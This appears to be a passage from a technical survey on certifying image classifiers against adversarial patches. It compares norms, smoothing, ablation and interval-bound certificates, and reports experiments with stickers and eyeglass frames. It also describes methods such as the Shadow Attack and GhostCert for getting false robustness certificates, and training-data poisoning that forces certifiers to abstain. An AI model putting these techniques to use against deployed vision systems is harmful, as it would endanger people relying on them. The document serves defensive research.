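Stickers and printed clothing are plainly visible, which suggests that they lie well outside certified radii. How far outside depends on the norm. A square patch is enough to work this out, because its size in every norm follows from how many pixel values it changes and by how much.

### A 32 × 32 patch in four norms

On a 224 × 224 color image, a 32 × 32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2%, and can change 3,072 of the 150,528 color values. If each of those 3,072 values changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the change measures 1 in L∞, √3,072 ≈ 55.4 in L2 and 3,072 in L1.

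An attacker can change a pixel value v by up to the larger of v and 1 − v, which is always at least 0.5. The largest possible patch change therefore measures between 27.7 and 55.4 in L2, depending on the picture. It reaches 55.4 only if every value under the patch starts at exactly 0 or 1, which is rare in photographs.

| Change to a 224 × 224 color picture | Pixels changed | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
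| 32 × 32 patch, each value changed by 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| 32 × 32 patch, each value changed by 0.5 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 1,536 |
| Object filling a quarter of the picture, each value changed by 0.1 | 12,544 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 3,763 |
| Noise over the whole picture, each value changed by 4/255 | 50,176 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 |

The bound of 4/255 in the last row is a common choice in research on L∞ robustness. The full patch changes pixels by up to 64 times this bound, and the milder patch by up to 32 times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that researchers usually picked such thresholds without giving concrete reasons, and that 12 of 22 recent conference papers reported results for only one threshold.

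The best smoothing results on ImageNet certify 29% of pictures at an L2 radius of 3. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already certified 17% at a radius of 3.5. A radius of 3 covers every possible change to three color pixels, because they have nine values, each can change by at most 1, and √9 = 3. If an attacker spreads the same distance evenly over a 32 × 32 patch, each value can change by only 0.054, or 14 of the 255 brightness steps. A sticker would have to match the surface beneath it almost exactly to stay within that limit.

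The third row roughly represents a 3D-printed object with a fairly faint texture. The texture changes each color much less than a sticker does, but the object covers so many pixels that the L2 size of the change is still more than six times the radius of 3.

The order is different in the L1 column, where the faint noise is larger than the milder patch. The patch exceeds the noise in L2 and L∞ because it concentrates its change in a few places, and those norms, especially L∞, give more weight to concentrated changes.

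When the camera is twice as far away, the same sticker covers about a quarter as many pixels, so its L2 size halves while its L∞ size stays roughly the same. The camera would have to be about 18 times as far away to bring the full patch down to an L2 size of 3, and the patch would then be less than two pixels wide.

### Norm balls and patch sets

For full-size pictures, as in the three-pixel example, neither the norm ball nor the patch set contains the other. The table shows how far patches can exceed the radii in use. Conversely, changing every value by one brightness step measures only 1/255 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2, but it alters all 50,176 pixels, so no patch smaller than the picture can produce it.

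*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) tests a patch-certified CIFAR-10 classifier by attacking it with L∞ noise over the whole image. The classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one under the same attack.

A certificate with a large enough radius would cover patches as well as noise. The L∞ ball of radius 1 and the L2 ball of radius 55.4 both contain every 32 × 32 patch.

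### Why L∞ certificates cannot cover patches

At an L∞ radius of 0.5, every ball contains the same picture. Let g be uniform gray, with all values at 0.5. For any picture x, each value lies between 0 and 1, so it differs from 0.5 by at most 0.5, and

‖x − g‖∞ ≤ 0.5.

Suppose a classifier F has certificates of radius 0.5 at two pictures, x and z. The first certificate implies F(x) = F(g) and the second implies F(z) = F(g), so F(x) = F(z). All pictures with such a certificate must therefore share one label. If x shows a panda and z shows a stop sign, F mislabels at least one of them.

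Certified accuracy at this radius cannot exceed 0.1% on ImageNet, whose validation set has 1,000 equally common classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the corresponding limit for two classes, which is 50% accuracy under attack.

An L∞ ball around a picture needs a radius of at least 0.5 to contain every patched version of it, even if the patch is a single pixel, because the attacker can change any value by that much. So no amount of training or computation can produce L∞ certificates that cover the whole patch threat model and are correct for pictures of more than one class.

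Certified regions around pictures of different classes would usually overlap at radii well below 0.5. If two pictures are a distance D apart, their midpoint lies D/2 from each, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have certificates of radius D/2 at both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between the closest training pictures of different classes. It was 0.212 in CIFAR-10 and 0.180 in Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes), excluding a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. A single certified radius for all the pictures therefore has to be below 0.106 in CIFAR-10 and 0.090 in Restricted ImageNet. The second limit is about 23/255, which allows radii several times the usual 4/255 but is too small to cover the changes a patch makes.

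Yang and colleagues also proved a converse: if all pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius r. Choosing the class with the nearest picture is enough, because a change of size r leaves a picture within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

This proves that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show how to find or certify one. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a special kind of network that achieves perfect certified robustness on any set of pictures with the required separation. It also cites a proof that interval bound propagation on conventional networks cannot do this for a certain set of three points.

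### Whether an L2 radius of 55 is possible

In L2, no single image lies within 55 of every 224 × 224 picture. Even uniform gray can be as far as 194 away, so balls of radius 55 around different pictures need not overlap. The midpoint argument still applies, but whether it rules out a certificate depends on the distances between real pictures.

Risse and colleagues measured these for several datasets, recording how far pictures were from the nearest picture of another class.

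| Dataset | Picture size | Smallest L2 distance | Largest L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 32 × 32 | 0.90 | 19.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3.61 | 18.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 5.24 | 47.49 |

A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture changes 75 values, so its L2 size can reach √75 = 8.66. Two pictures of different classes need to be more than 17.3 apart for both to have certificates of that radius. The most isolated picture in the sample, at 18.57, barely meets this condition. If the colors under the patch are all mid-gray, the patch reaches only 4.33 and the pictures need to be only 8.66 apart, but the closest pairs are nearer than that.

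The closest pair of traffic signs is 0.90 apart, so the two signs cannot both have a certified radius of 0.45 or more. A single color pixel can change by √3, or about 1.73, which is almost four times that radius.

None of these datasets has pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, but Tiny ImageNet allows a rough estimate. Enlarging a 64 × 64 picture to 224 × 224 by repeating its pixels multiplies every L2 distance by 3.5, so the range of 5.24 to 47.49 becomes about 18 to 166. Two certificates with a radius of 55.4 require a distance of at least about 111, and two with a radius of 27.7 require at least about 55. The closest pairs are too close together for every picture to have a certified radius of 55, but the most isolated pictures could in principle have one.

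Smoothing is unlikely to certify a radius of 55. With 10,000 noisy copies, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 55 would require a σ of about 17 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the classifier would have to recognize the object through that noise almost every time.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a more general limit on robustness, which applies to any classifier, including a person at a screen. The theorem covers all possible arrays of pixel values, so the limit may not hold for photographs alone. It applies to each class that contains no more than half of these arrays. With 224 × 224 pixels, three colors and 256 brightness levels, the formula implies that fewer than half the pictures in such a class can be robust to an L2 change of 4.7. This is because most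 of a set lies close to its boundary in spaces with so many dimensions.

However, nearly all possible arrays look like random static, and very few are photographs. A classifier could be robust on every photograph and still satisfy the theorem by being fragile on static. The measured distances between photographs are therefore better evidence here, although they cover only the pictures in the samples.

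### Counting pixels with L0

L0 suits a patch better than L2 or L∞ because it ignores how much each pixel changes. In this setting, researchers usually count pixels instead of separate color values, so an m × m patch is an L0 change of m² pixels. A certificate for any 1,024 changed pixels covers every 32 × 32 patch, whatever its colors.

An L0 certificate that covers a patch also has to hold for every other set of the same number of pixels, however scattered. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, while there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

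Randomized ablation is the standard way to obtain a robustness certificate against sparse attacks. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replace the rest with a marker for "no information", which the classifier can distinguish from black. The classifier labels thousands of these partial copies of the image, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

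An attacker can influence a vote only if the fragment includes an attacked pixel. For a picture of h × w pixels and an m × m patch, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(hw − m², k) / C(hw, k) ≈ km² / hw,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The approximation holds when both k and m² are much smaller than hw. If the winning label has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, it keeps a majority even when the attacker turns every vote that includes an attacked pixel.

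Levine and Feizi illustrated the formula in 2020 with a 3 × 3 patch on an 8 × 8 picture and k = 4. The patch covers 9 of the 64 pixels and leaves 55 untouched. The probability that all four sampled pixels miss it is

(55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) = 0.537,

so Δ = 0.463. The winning label needs more than 96.3% of the votes, although the classifier sees only four pixels at a time. Four adjacent pixels in a 2 × 2 block would touch the patch with a probability of only 0.25, which is the idea behind structured ablation.

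If the fragments contain few pixels, the classifier often cannot recognize the object, but if they contain many, they overlap the patch too often. Once Δ reaches 0.5, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. Levine and Feizi's tests with 5 × 5 patches show both effects on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The values of Δ below are calculated from the formula.

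| Dataset | Pixels kept | Δ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 784 | 0.15 | 32.44% | 7.58% |
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | 0.28 | 75.02% | 5.40% |
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 0.48 | 90.36% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 1,024 | 0.46 | 68.28% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 1,024 | 0.72 | 74.68% | 0% |

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.28%, compared with 57.58% for structured ablation. Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of k, since the team tried no value below 25 on CIFAR-10. But the formula doesn't allow k to be much larger than 25, because Δ passes 0.5 at 28 pixels.

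For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, the classifier could keep at most 33 of the 50,176 pixels. It would have to classify the object correctly from those scattered pixels almost every time.

### Later sparse certificates

Randomized ablation works better when the attacker can change only a few pixels. In a comparison by Chiang and colleagues, it certified 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to one pixel, 61.3% against four and 45.0% against ten, which is enough to cover a 3 × 3 patch. On ImageNet, the median certificate in the original work was 16 pixels, the size of a 4 × 4 patch.

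Better mathematics has done little to change this. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derived a certificate for randomized ablation that is substantially better than L0 certificates converted from L2. It also proved that the bound is almost tight, so a large improvement would require a different kind of noise or more information about the classifier than its votes.

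Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds instead. If an attacker can change k values, a neuron's output can shift by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. For weights of (1, −2, 1) and one changed value, the shift is at most 2. Later layers use ordinary interval arithmetic. Against ten changed pixels, this method certified 86.8% of MNIST pictures, compared with 29.2% for randomized ablation. On CIFAR-10, it certified only 25.6%. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compared another sparse method, Box-NN, with randomized ablation on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Both datasets contain small gray pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence about photographs.

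Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, removed the randomness from L0 ablation, so the certificates hold with certainty. They divided the pixels into α fixed groups and had the classifier vote once on each group, so each attacked pixel can change only one vote. Their version took 0.13 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU, compared with 16 seconds on four GPUs for the random version.

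These certificates are also somewhat smaller. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two, so even a unanimous vote can certify against at most α/2 attacked pixels. The largest α in the ImageNet tests was 100, which limits the certificate to 50 pixels, enough for a 7 × 7 patch.

### Fractional norms

The main subject of the 2022 paper is a family of measures between L0 and L1. For a power p between 0 and 1, the size of a change δ is

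‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Lp "norms" with p between 0 and 1 are not true norms, because they violate the triangle inequality. Levine and Feizi describe them as "soft" versions of L0. Under L0, a value that changes by 0.01 counts as much as one that changes by 1. With p = 1/2, the smaller change adds 0.1 to the sum and the larger adds 1. This might suit a physical attack that replaces some pixels completely and slightly affects others, such as a sticker with a faint shadow.

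This certificate also relies on hiding information from the classifier. For each value, the classifier usually receives nothing and sometimes receives a randomly placed interval that contains the value. The method sets the probabilities so that changing a value by δᵢ can affect at most a share |δᵢ|ᵖ/α of the votes. With a larger α, the method hides more information and can certify a larger radius.

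The reported radii look large. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 52.58% and a certified accuracy of 14.19% at a radius of 210 for p = 1/2. An ImageNet classifier certified many images at a radius close to 80 and kept a clean accuracy above 50%.

However, this measure has a very different scale from L2. Changing N values by 1 each gives a size of N², so a radius of 210 covers 14 fully changed values, and a radius of 80 covers about nine. Nine values make up three color pixels, which an L2 radius of 3 also covers. A 5 × 5 color patch changes 75 values and has a size of 5,625, and a 32 × 32 patch has a size of more than nine million. Changing each value by 0.5 instead of 1 only halves these sizes.

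Raising α enough to cover a patch would be difficult without losing accuracy. The method can cover at most α/2 fully changed values, so a 5 × 5 color patch, which has 75 values, requires an α of at least 150. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of individual votes fell from 90.16% at α = 1 to 52.34% at α = 30.

L0 and related fractional norms ignore where changes occur in an image. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) accounts for location by dividing the image into separate groups of pixels and limiting both how many groups the attacker can change and how much each can change. If each group is a square block, this excludes most of the scattered changes that an L0 certificate has to cover. But a patch that covers the corner where four blocks meet changes all four, so the verifier has to allow for more altered pixels than the patch contains.

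## Norm-robust models tested against stickers and eyeglass frames

A model may resist larger changes than its certificate guarantees, so training for norm robustness could also help against stickers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They used two standard methods to make classifiers robust in a pixel norm, then attacked them with stickers on stop signs and with patterned eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition.

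### Models, defenses and attacks

Wu and colleagues built the face classifier from VGGFace, an existing face-recognition network, to tell ten people apart. It labeled 98.94% of the test photographs correctly. For road signs, they trained LISA-CNN, the small network that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked, on 16 kinds of US sign. It labeled 98.69% of 1,148 validation pictures correctly, including all 40 stop signs that they set aside for the sticker attack. The face pictures were 224 × 224 pixels and the sign pictures were 32 × 32.

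The first defense was adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack alters during training. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, and pulls back any value that leaves the allowed L∞ range. Training worked with ranges of 4/255 and 8/255 but made no progress with 16/255. A curriculum version, which started at 4/255 and doubled the range in stages, reached 16/255 and 32/255.

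The second defense was randomized smoothing, the only one of the two that comes with a certificate. It used noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 1,000 noisy copies of each picture.

The attacker knew each model's internals and counted any wrong label as a success. The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the picture. The attack tried five starting colors, kept the best, and adjusted the colors inside the frames for up to 300 steps. On the stop signs, it changed only small rectangles in the positions the Eykholt team had used, for up to 1,000 steps.

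These tests all added the frames and stickers to images digitally. The attacker did not need printable colors or a pattern that works from many angles, so the models might do better against real frames and stickers.

### Accuracy under attack

Adversarial training at 8/255 was the best defense against the eyeglass frames, but it left accuracy below 40% under strong attacks and reduced accuracy on unaltered faces to below 70%. The curriculum versions were more accurate on unaltered faces but far less robust. With smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and was often close to zero under strong ones.

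Smoothing did better on the stop signs. The table gives the share of the 40 signs that each model still recognized, using the best version of each defense.

| Classifier | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, curriculum to 16/255 | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

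At 1,000 steps, adversarial training saved only seven more signs than no defense. The smoothing figures are averages over five runs, because single runs gave inconsistent results. Choosing the best version of each defense after seeing the results makes both look better than they are.

Wu and colleagues do not explain why smoothing did so much better on signs than on faces, but picture size may be part of the reason. The frames contain about 9,800 color values, so the largest change they allow has an L2 norm between 49 and 99, depending on the face. For stickers covering 5% of a 32 × 32 picture, the largest change is at most about 12.

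Even a perturbation of norm 12 is well outside what smoothing can certify here. With 1,000 noisy copies and the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the certified radius cannot exceed about 2.5σ, or 2.5 at the highest noise level. The attacks broke no certificates because they lay outside the certified set. The experiments tested whether robustness extends beyond that set, and for these models it mostly did not.

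### Why the defenses failed

One possible explanation is that norm robustness is so hard to learn that the models never acquired it. Another is that they acquired it, but it helped little against frames and stickers. To decide between these, Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of models with the norm-bounded changes those models were trained to resist, using 20 steps of PGD.

| Task and attack | Undefended | Norm-robust model |
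|---|---|---|
| Faces, L∞ change of 8/255 | 0% | 73.6% (curriculum to 16/255) |
| Faces, L2 change of 3 | 3.2% | 83.0% (smoothing, σ = 1) |
| Signs, L∞ change of 8/255 | 24.7% | 86.8% (curriculum to 16/255) |
| Signs, L2 change of 1 | 25.8% | 76.1% (smoothing, σ = 0.5) |
| Signs, L2 change of 3 | 3.6% | 26.2% (smoothing, σ = 1) |

The smoothed face classifier kept 83% accuracy against an attack that almost completely defeated the undefended one, but the eyeglass frames reduced its accuracy to below 20%. This supports the second explanation, that the norm ball is a poor model of the physical attack.

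The control does not show whether the size or the shape of the change matters more. An L∞ change of 8/255 over a whole face picture has an L2 norm of about 12, so the change made by the frames could be several times larger in L2 as well as more concentrated.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

Stickers and eyeglass frames cover a limited part of the picture, so Wu and colleagues trained new models on pictures in which an attacker had placed one adversarial rectangle. They call this method defense against occlusion attacks. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign picture.

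Finding the worst rectangle exactly would mean optimizing its colors at every possible position. Instead, the attack first slides a plain gray rectangle across the picture, a few pixels at a time, to find the position where it increases the network's error most. It then uses PGD to optimize the colors at that position only. A faster version uses the size of the gradient to narrow the search to 10 or 30 promising positions.

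Against 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the best rectangle-trained model recognized 90.5% of the stop signs, compared with 62.5% for smoothing. The worst combination of rectangle shape and training settings still reached 71%. The best model's accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds fell from 98.69% to 92.51%. Rectangle training also did much better than the norm-based defenses against eyeglass frames and against masks shaped like triangles and a heart, none of which are rectangular.

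A further test used a square version of the universal patch from Brown and colleagues, which the attacker designs once and then puts on any face:

| Share of face picture covered | Undefended | Adversarial training, curriculum to 16/255 | Smoothing, σ = 1 | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
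| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% |

Both norm-robust models did worse than the undefended model against the two smaller patches, although smoothing with σ = 0.5 did not. The model trained on rectangles remained robust to patches twice the size of its training rectangles, but failed when the patch size reached 25%.

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), which trains on patches whose colors and position the attacker optimizes together, points out that a universal patch is a weaker attack than one designed for a particular picture. This objection applies to the patch table but not to the frames and stickers, which the attack optimized for each picture. Both sets of figures are upper limits on robustness, because rectangle training comes with no certificate.

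Rectangle training also gave face models little protection against norm-bounded noise. With an L∞ change of 4/255, the rectangle-trained models labeled between 0.4% and 3.4% of pictures correctly, and the undefended model 1.7%. This noise has an L2 size of only 6, while a rectangle covering a tenth of the picture can produce a change of 60. The size of a change therefore cannot fully explain which attacks succeed, since models that resist a large change in one region can fail against a much smaller one spread over the picture. Rectangle training helped somewhat against this noise on road signs, where the trained models labeled 77% to 80% of pictures correctly, compared with 62% for the undefended model.

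### Tests on larger models

Results from ten faces and 40 stop signs are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested 127 ImageNet classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. They optimized ten patches of 50 × 50 pixels, each about 5% of the picture, on three older networks, then pasted them into 5,000 pictures with random rotations and shifts.

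| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | With patch | Labeled as the patch's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
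| Best model trained on extra data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained models lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, and the two ordinary models in the table lost 23 and 28. The patches almost never made an adversarially trained model predict the label they were designed to produce. Adversarial training therefore seems to have helped somewhat, but Pintor and colleagues note that it helps much less against patches than against the changes these models were trained to resist. The model trained on extra data was more accurate than any of the adversarially trained models, with and without a patch.

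This attack was much weaker than the one on faces and signs because the patches were optimized on other networks. Patches optimized on each model would probably cause more errors and could change the ranking. None of the 15 models for which Pintor and colleagues give individual figures uses smoothing, the method that most L2 certificates rely on, so the comparison adds little evidence about it.

Researchers have since applied patch training to object detectors. *IPG* (2025) reports high detection scores for a detector tested on the kind of patches it was trained on. It also reruns the attack on the trained detector, a more informative test because a real attacker can design a new patch after the defense is in place.

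### Valid certificates for wrong labels

In the experiments above, the attacker only needed to cause a wrong label. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposed using a run-time robustness check to accept or reject inputs, and reported that this protected networks from adversarial examples. With this defense, the attacker needs an input that gets a wrong label and also passes the check.

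A certifier can work correctly and still certify the wrong person, because the certificate is centered on the image it receives. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 1 receives an image of a face with adversarial frames, and the lower confidence bound on the wrong person's share of the vote is 90%. The certified radius is then 1.28, the same as it would be for the right person with that share.

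The attacker does have to move the picture far enough. Let the original have a certificate of radius R for the correct label, and let the altered picture have one of radius R′ for a wrong label. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the distance D between the two pictures must satisfy

D ≥ R + R′.

A large false assurance therefore requires a correspondingly large change. But L2 distance is a poor guide to what people notice, so a change can be large by that measure and still be hard to see.

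#### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to attack the label and the certificate together. They look for a change δ that maximizes

−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ),

where ȳ is a wrong label. For a smoothed classifier, L is the average loss for ȳ over several hundred noisy copies, so lowering it makes the copies agree on the wrong label and thereby enlarges the certificate. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C limits the average shift in each color channel, total variation (TV) keeps the change smooth, and Dissim keeps the changes to red, green and blue alike. The result mostly lightens and darkens areas of the picture, much as a shadow would. None of these terms sets a limit on the L2 norm.

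On CIFAR-10, the attack found a wrong label for every picture on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
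| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. They tried ten wrong labels on ImageNet to save computation, so they may have missed some larger radii. On CIFAR-10, a system that accepted only pictures with large radii would have favored the attacked ones.

They also attacked networks certified with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds, again on CIFAR-10. At an L∞ radius of 2/255, the larger networks correctly labeled and certified an average of 46.1% of natural images. After the attack, they mislabeled and certified 50.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its table.) Interval certificates involve no sampling error, so the problem is not limited to smoothing.

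#### Ghost certificates

Smoothing remains the method that scales best to large datasets and models, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). In *Certified but Fooled!*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether getting a false certificate from smoothing requires a change as large as the Shadow Attack's. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only selected regions of the picture. One program divides the picture into objects and areas, and another finds the parts that matter most to the classifier's decision. GhostCert keeps the areas that overlap most with those parts and runs PGD inside them, averaging over noisy copies and keeping the L2 size of the change within a set budget between 2 and 10.

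In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed the picture by 13.28 in L2 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. GhostCert changed it by 4 and obtained 1.23. A unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 would also give 1.23, so this may have been the largest certificate the system could issue.

An L2 change of 4 is small compared with the change a sticker makes. Spread evenly over a quarter of a 224 × 224 picture, it alters each color value there by about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

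Vo and colleagues used 100 correctly labeled ImageNet pictures for each model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced a wrong label for nearly all the pictures, while the Shadow Attack leveled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label with a certificate, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%, and both rates fell at higher noise levels. DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer, was the strongest defense, but GhostCert still succeeded on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on the budget, with certified radii similar to or slightly smaller than the Shadow Attack's.

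Paid raters judged the GhostCert picture more natural than the Shadow Attack picture in 58% to 74% of comparisons. This is evidence that GhostCert is less conspicuous, but not that people would fail to notice either attack. Both attacks are digital, and the papers do not test whether such faint changes would survive printing and photography.

### What a certificate proves at run time

GhostCert's certificate of radius 1.23 is valid, but it does not cover the original picture, which lies 4 away. A certificate can be false, however, if the certifier has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier certifier for Lipschitz networks approved any output whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the network could search for an input that produced equal scores and have it certified at any radius. Fixing the bug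 removes these false certificates but offers no protection against the Shadow Attack or GhostCert.

A run-time certificate cannot show that a picture is unaltered, since an altered picture can have one too. Descriptions of these certificates sometimes claim otherwise. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write that one can guarantee "that the input was not manipulated by an attacker". The user can conclude that the label matches the original picture's only if they know from another source that the attacker stayed within the certified radius. Nobody can assume this about a camera pointed at a street. A certificate built for patches covers a set of changes that includes stickers, so it needs a different assumption about the attacker.

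Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii, because such examples often lie near a boundary between labels, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support. The CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues show that an attacker can reverse this tendency.

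Publishing the radii can help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use them to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. While the label is still correct, the radius shows how far the next step must go to have any chance of changing it. Once the label is wrong, the radius shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original with the label staying wrong. This attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller. The researchers recommend keeping certificates confidential.

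A model that refuses to answer without a certificate has a further weakness, because an attacker can try to make it refuse. In Vo and colleagues' tests with a chosen label, a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the pictures when GhostCert was allowed an L2 change of only 2. Lorenz and colleagues caused refusals by poisoning 1% of the training data. A trigger pattern in the picture could then reduce the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points, leaving nearly every decision to whatever backup the system has, such as a human operator.

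## Patch certificates from interval bounds and from voting

Researchers turned to proofs against patches because attackers kept defeating the filters meant to remove patches. Chiang and colleagues' adaptive attack on one filter, Local Gradient Smoothing, cut accuracy from 78% to 14% with 42 × 42 patches and from 71% to 3% with 60 × 60 patches. The filter's designers had reported that it withstood one of the most effective attacks on such filters.

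The other filter they broke, Digital Watermarking, always hides some part of the picture, so when there is no patch it tends to hide part of the object. In one CIFAR-10 test with 5 × 5 patches, classifiers using this filter correctly labeled 45.3% of the clean pictures and 59.3% of the patched ones. When the attacker took the filter into account, accuracy on patched pictures fell to 15.6%.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks still routinely break uncertified defenses, and gives this as the reason for wanting proofs.

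### Interval bounds for every patch location

Chiang and colleagues published the first certificate for the patch threat model, an adaptation of interval bound propagation. An L∞ certificate gives every pixel a narrow range of values. For a patch at a known location, the certifier instead lets each pixel under the patch range from 0 to 1 and keeps all other pixels at their actual values. It passes these limits through the network as usual and calculates a margin for each wrong label y at that location l:

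m(l, y) = lowest possible score of the correct label − highest possible score of y.

The attacker chooses the location, so the certifier repeats this for every location and keeps the worst margin for each label. If all these margins are positive, no patch of that size can change the label.

In the three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), suppose that "stop sign" leads "speed limit" by x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1, which is 1.1. A one-pixel patch on the first pixel can move this lead anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9. On the second pixel the range is 0.1 to 2.1, and on the third it is 0.2 to 1.2. The smallest possible lead is 0.1, so no one-pixel patch can change the label. The certifier has to treat each location separately because if all three pixels could vary at once, the lead could fall to −1 and the certificate would fail.

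A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible locations in a CIFAR-10 picture. Checking them all is practical after training, but training has to repeat the calculation many times for every picture. Chiang and colleagues therefore also trained on ten random locations per picture, or on locations that a second network predicted to be the worst. Training a small network on all locations took 45.8 GPU-hours and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0%. Training on ten random locations took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%. The time saved let them train a larger network, which reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Training that network on all locations would have taken almost 15 days.

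Loose bounds explain only a small part of the low certified accuracy. Averaged over three smaller networks, certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches was 24.9%, and accuracy under an actual attack was 29.1%, so tighter bounds could have added at most about four percentage points. Training the networks to keep their intervals narrow caused the larger loss. Their clean accuracy was 33.9%, compared with 66.5% for undefended networks.

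The method handles patches of other shapes well, because the certifier can check any list of regions. The larger network was trained only on squares, but its certified accuracy against rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms of about 25 pixels was between 25.1% and 30.7%.

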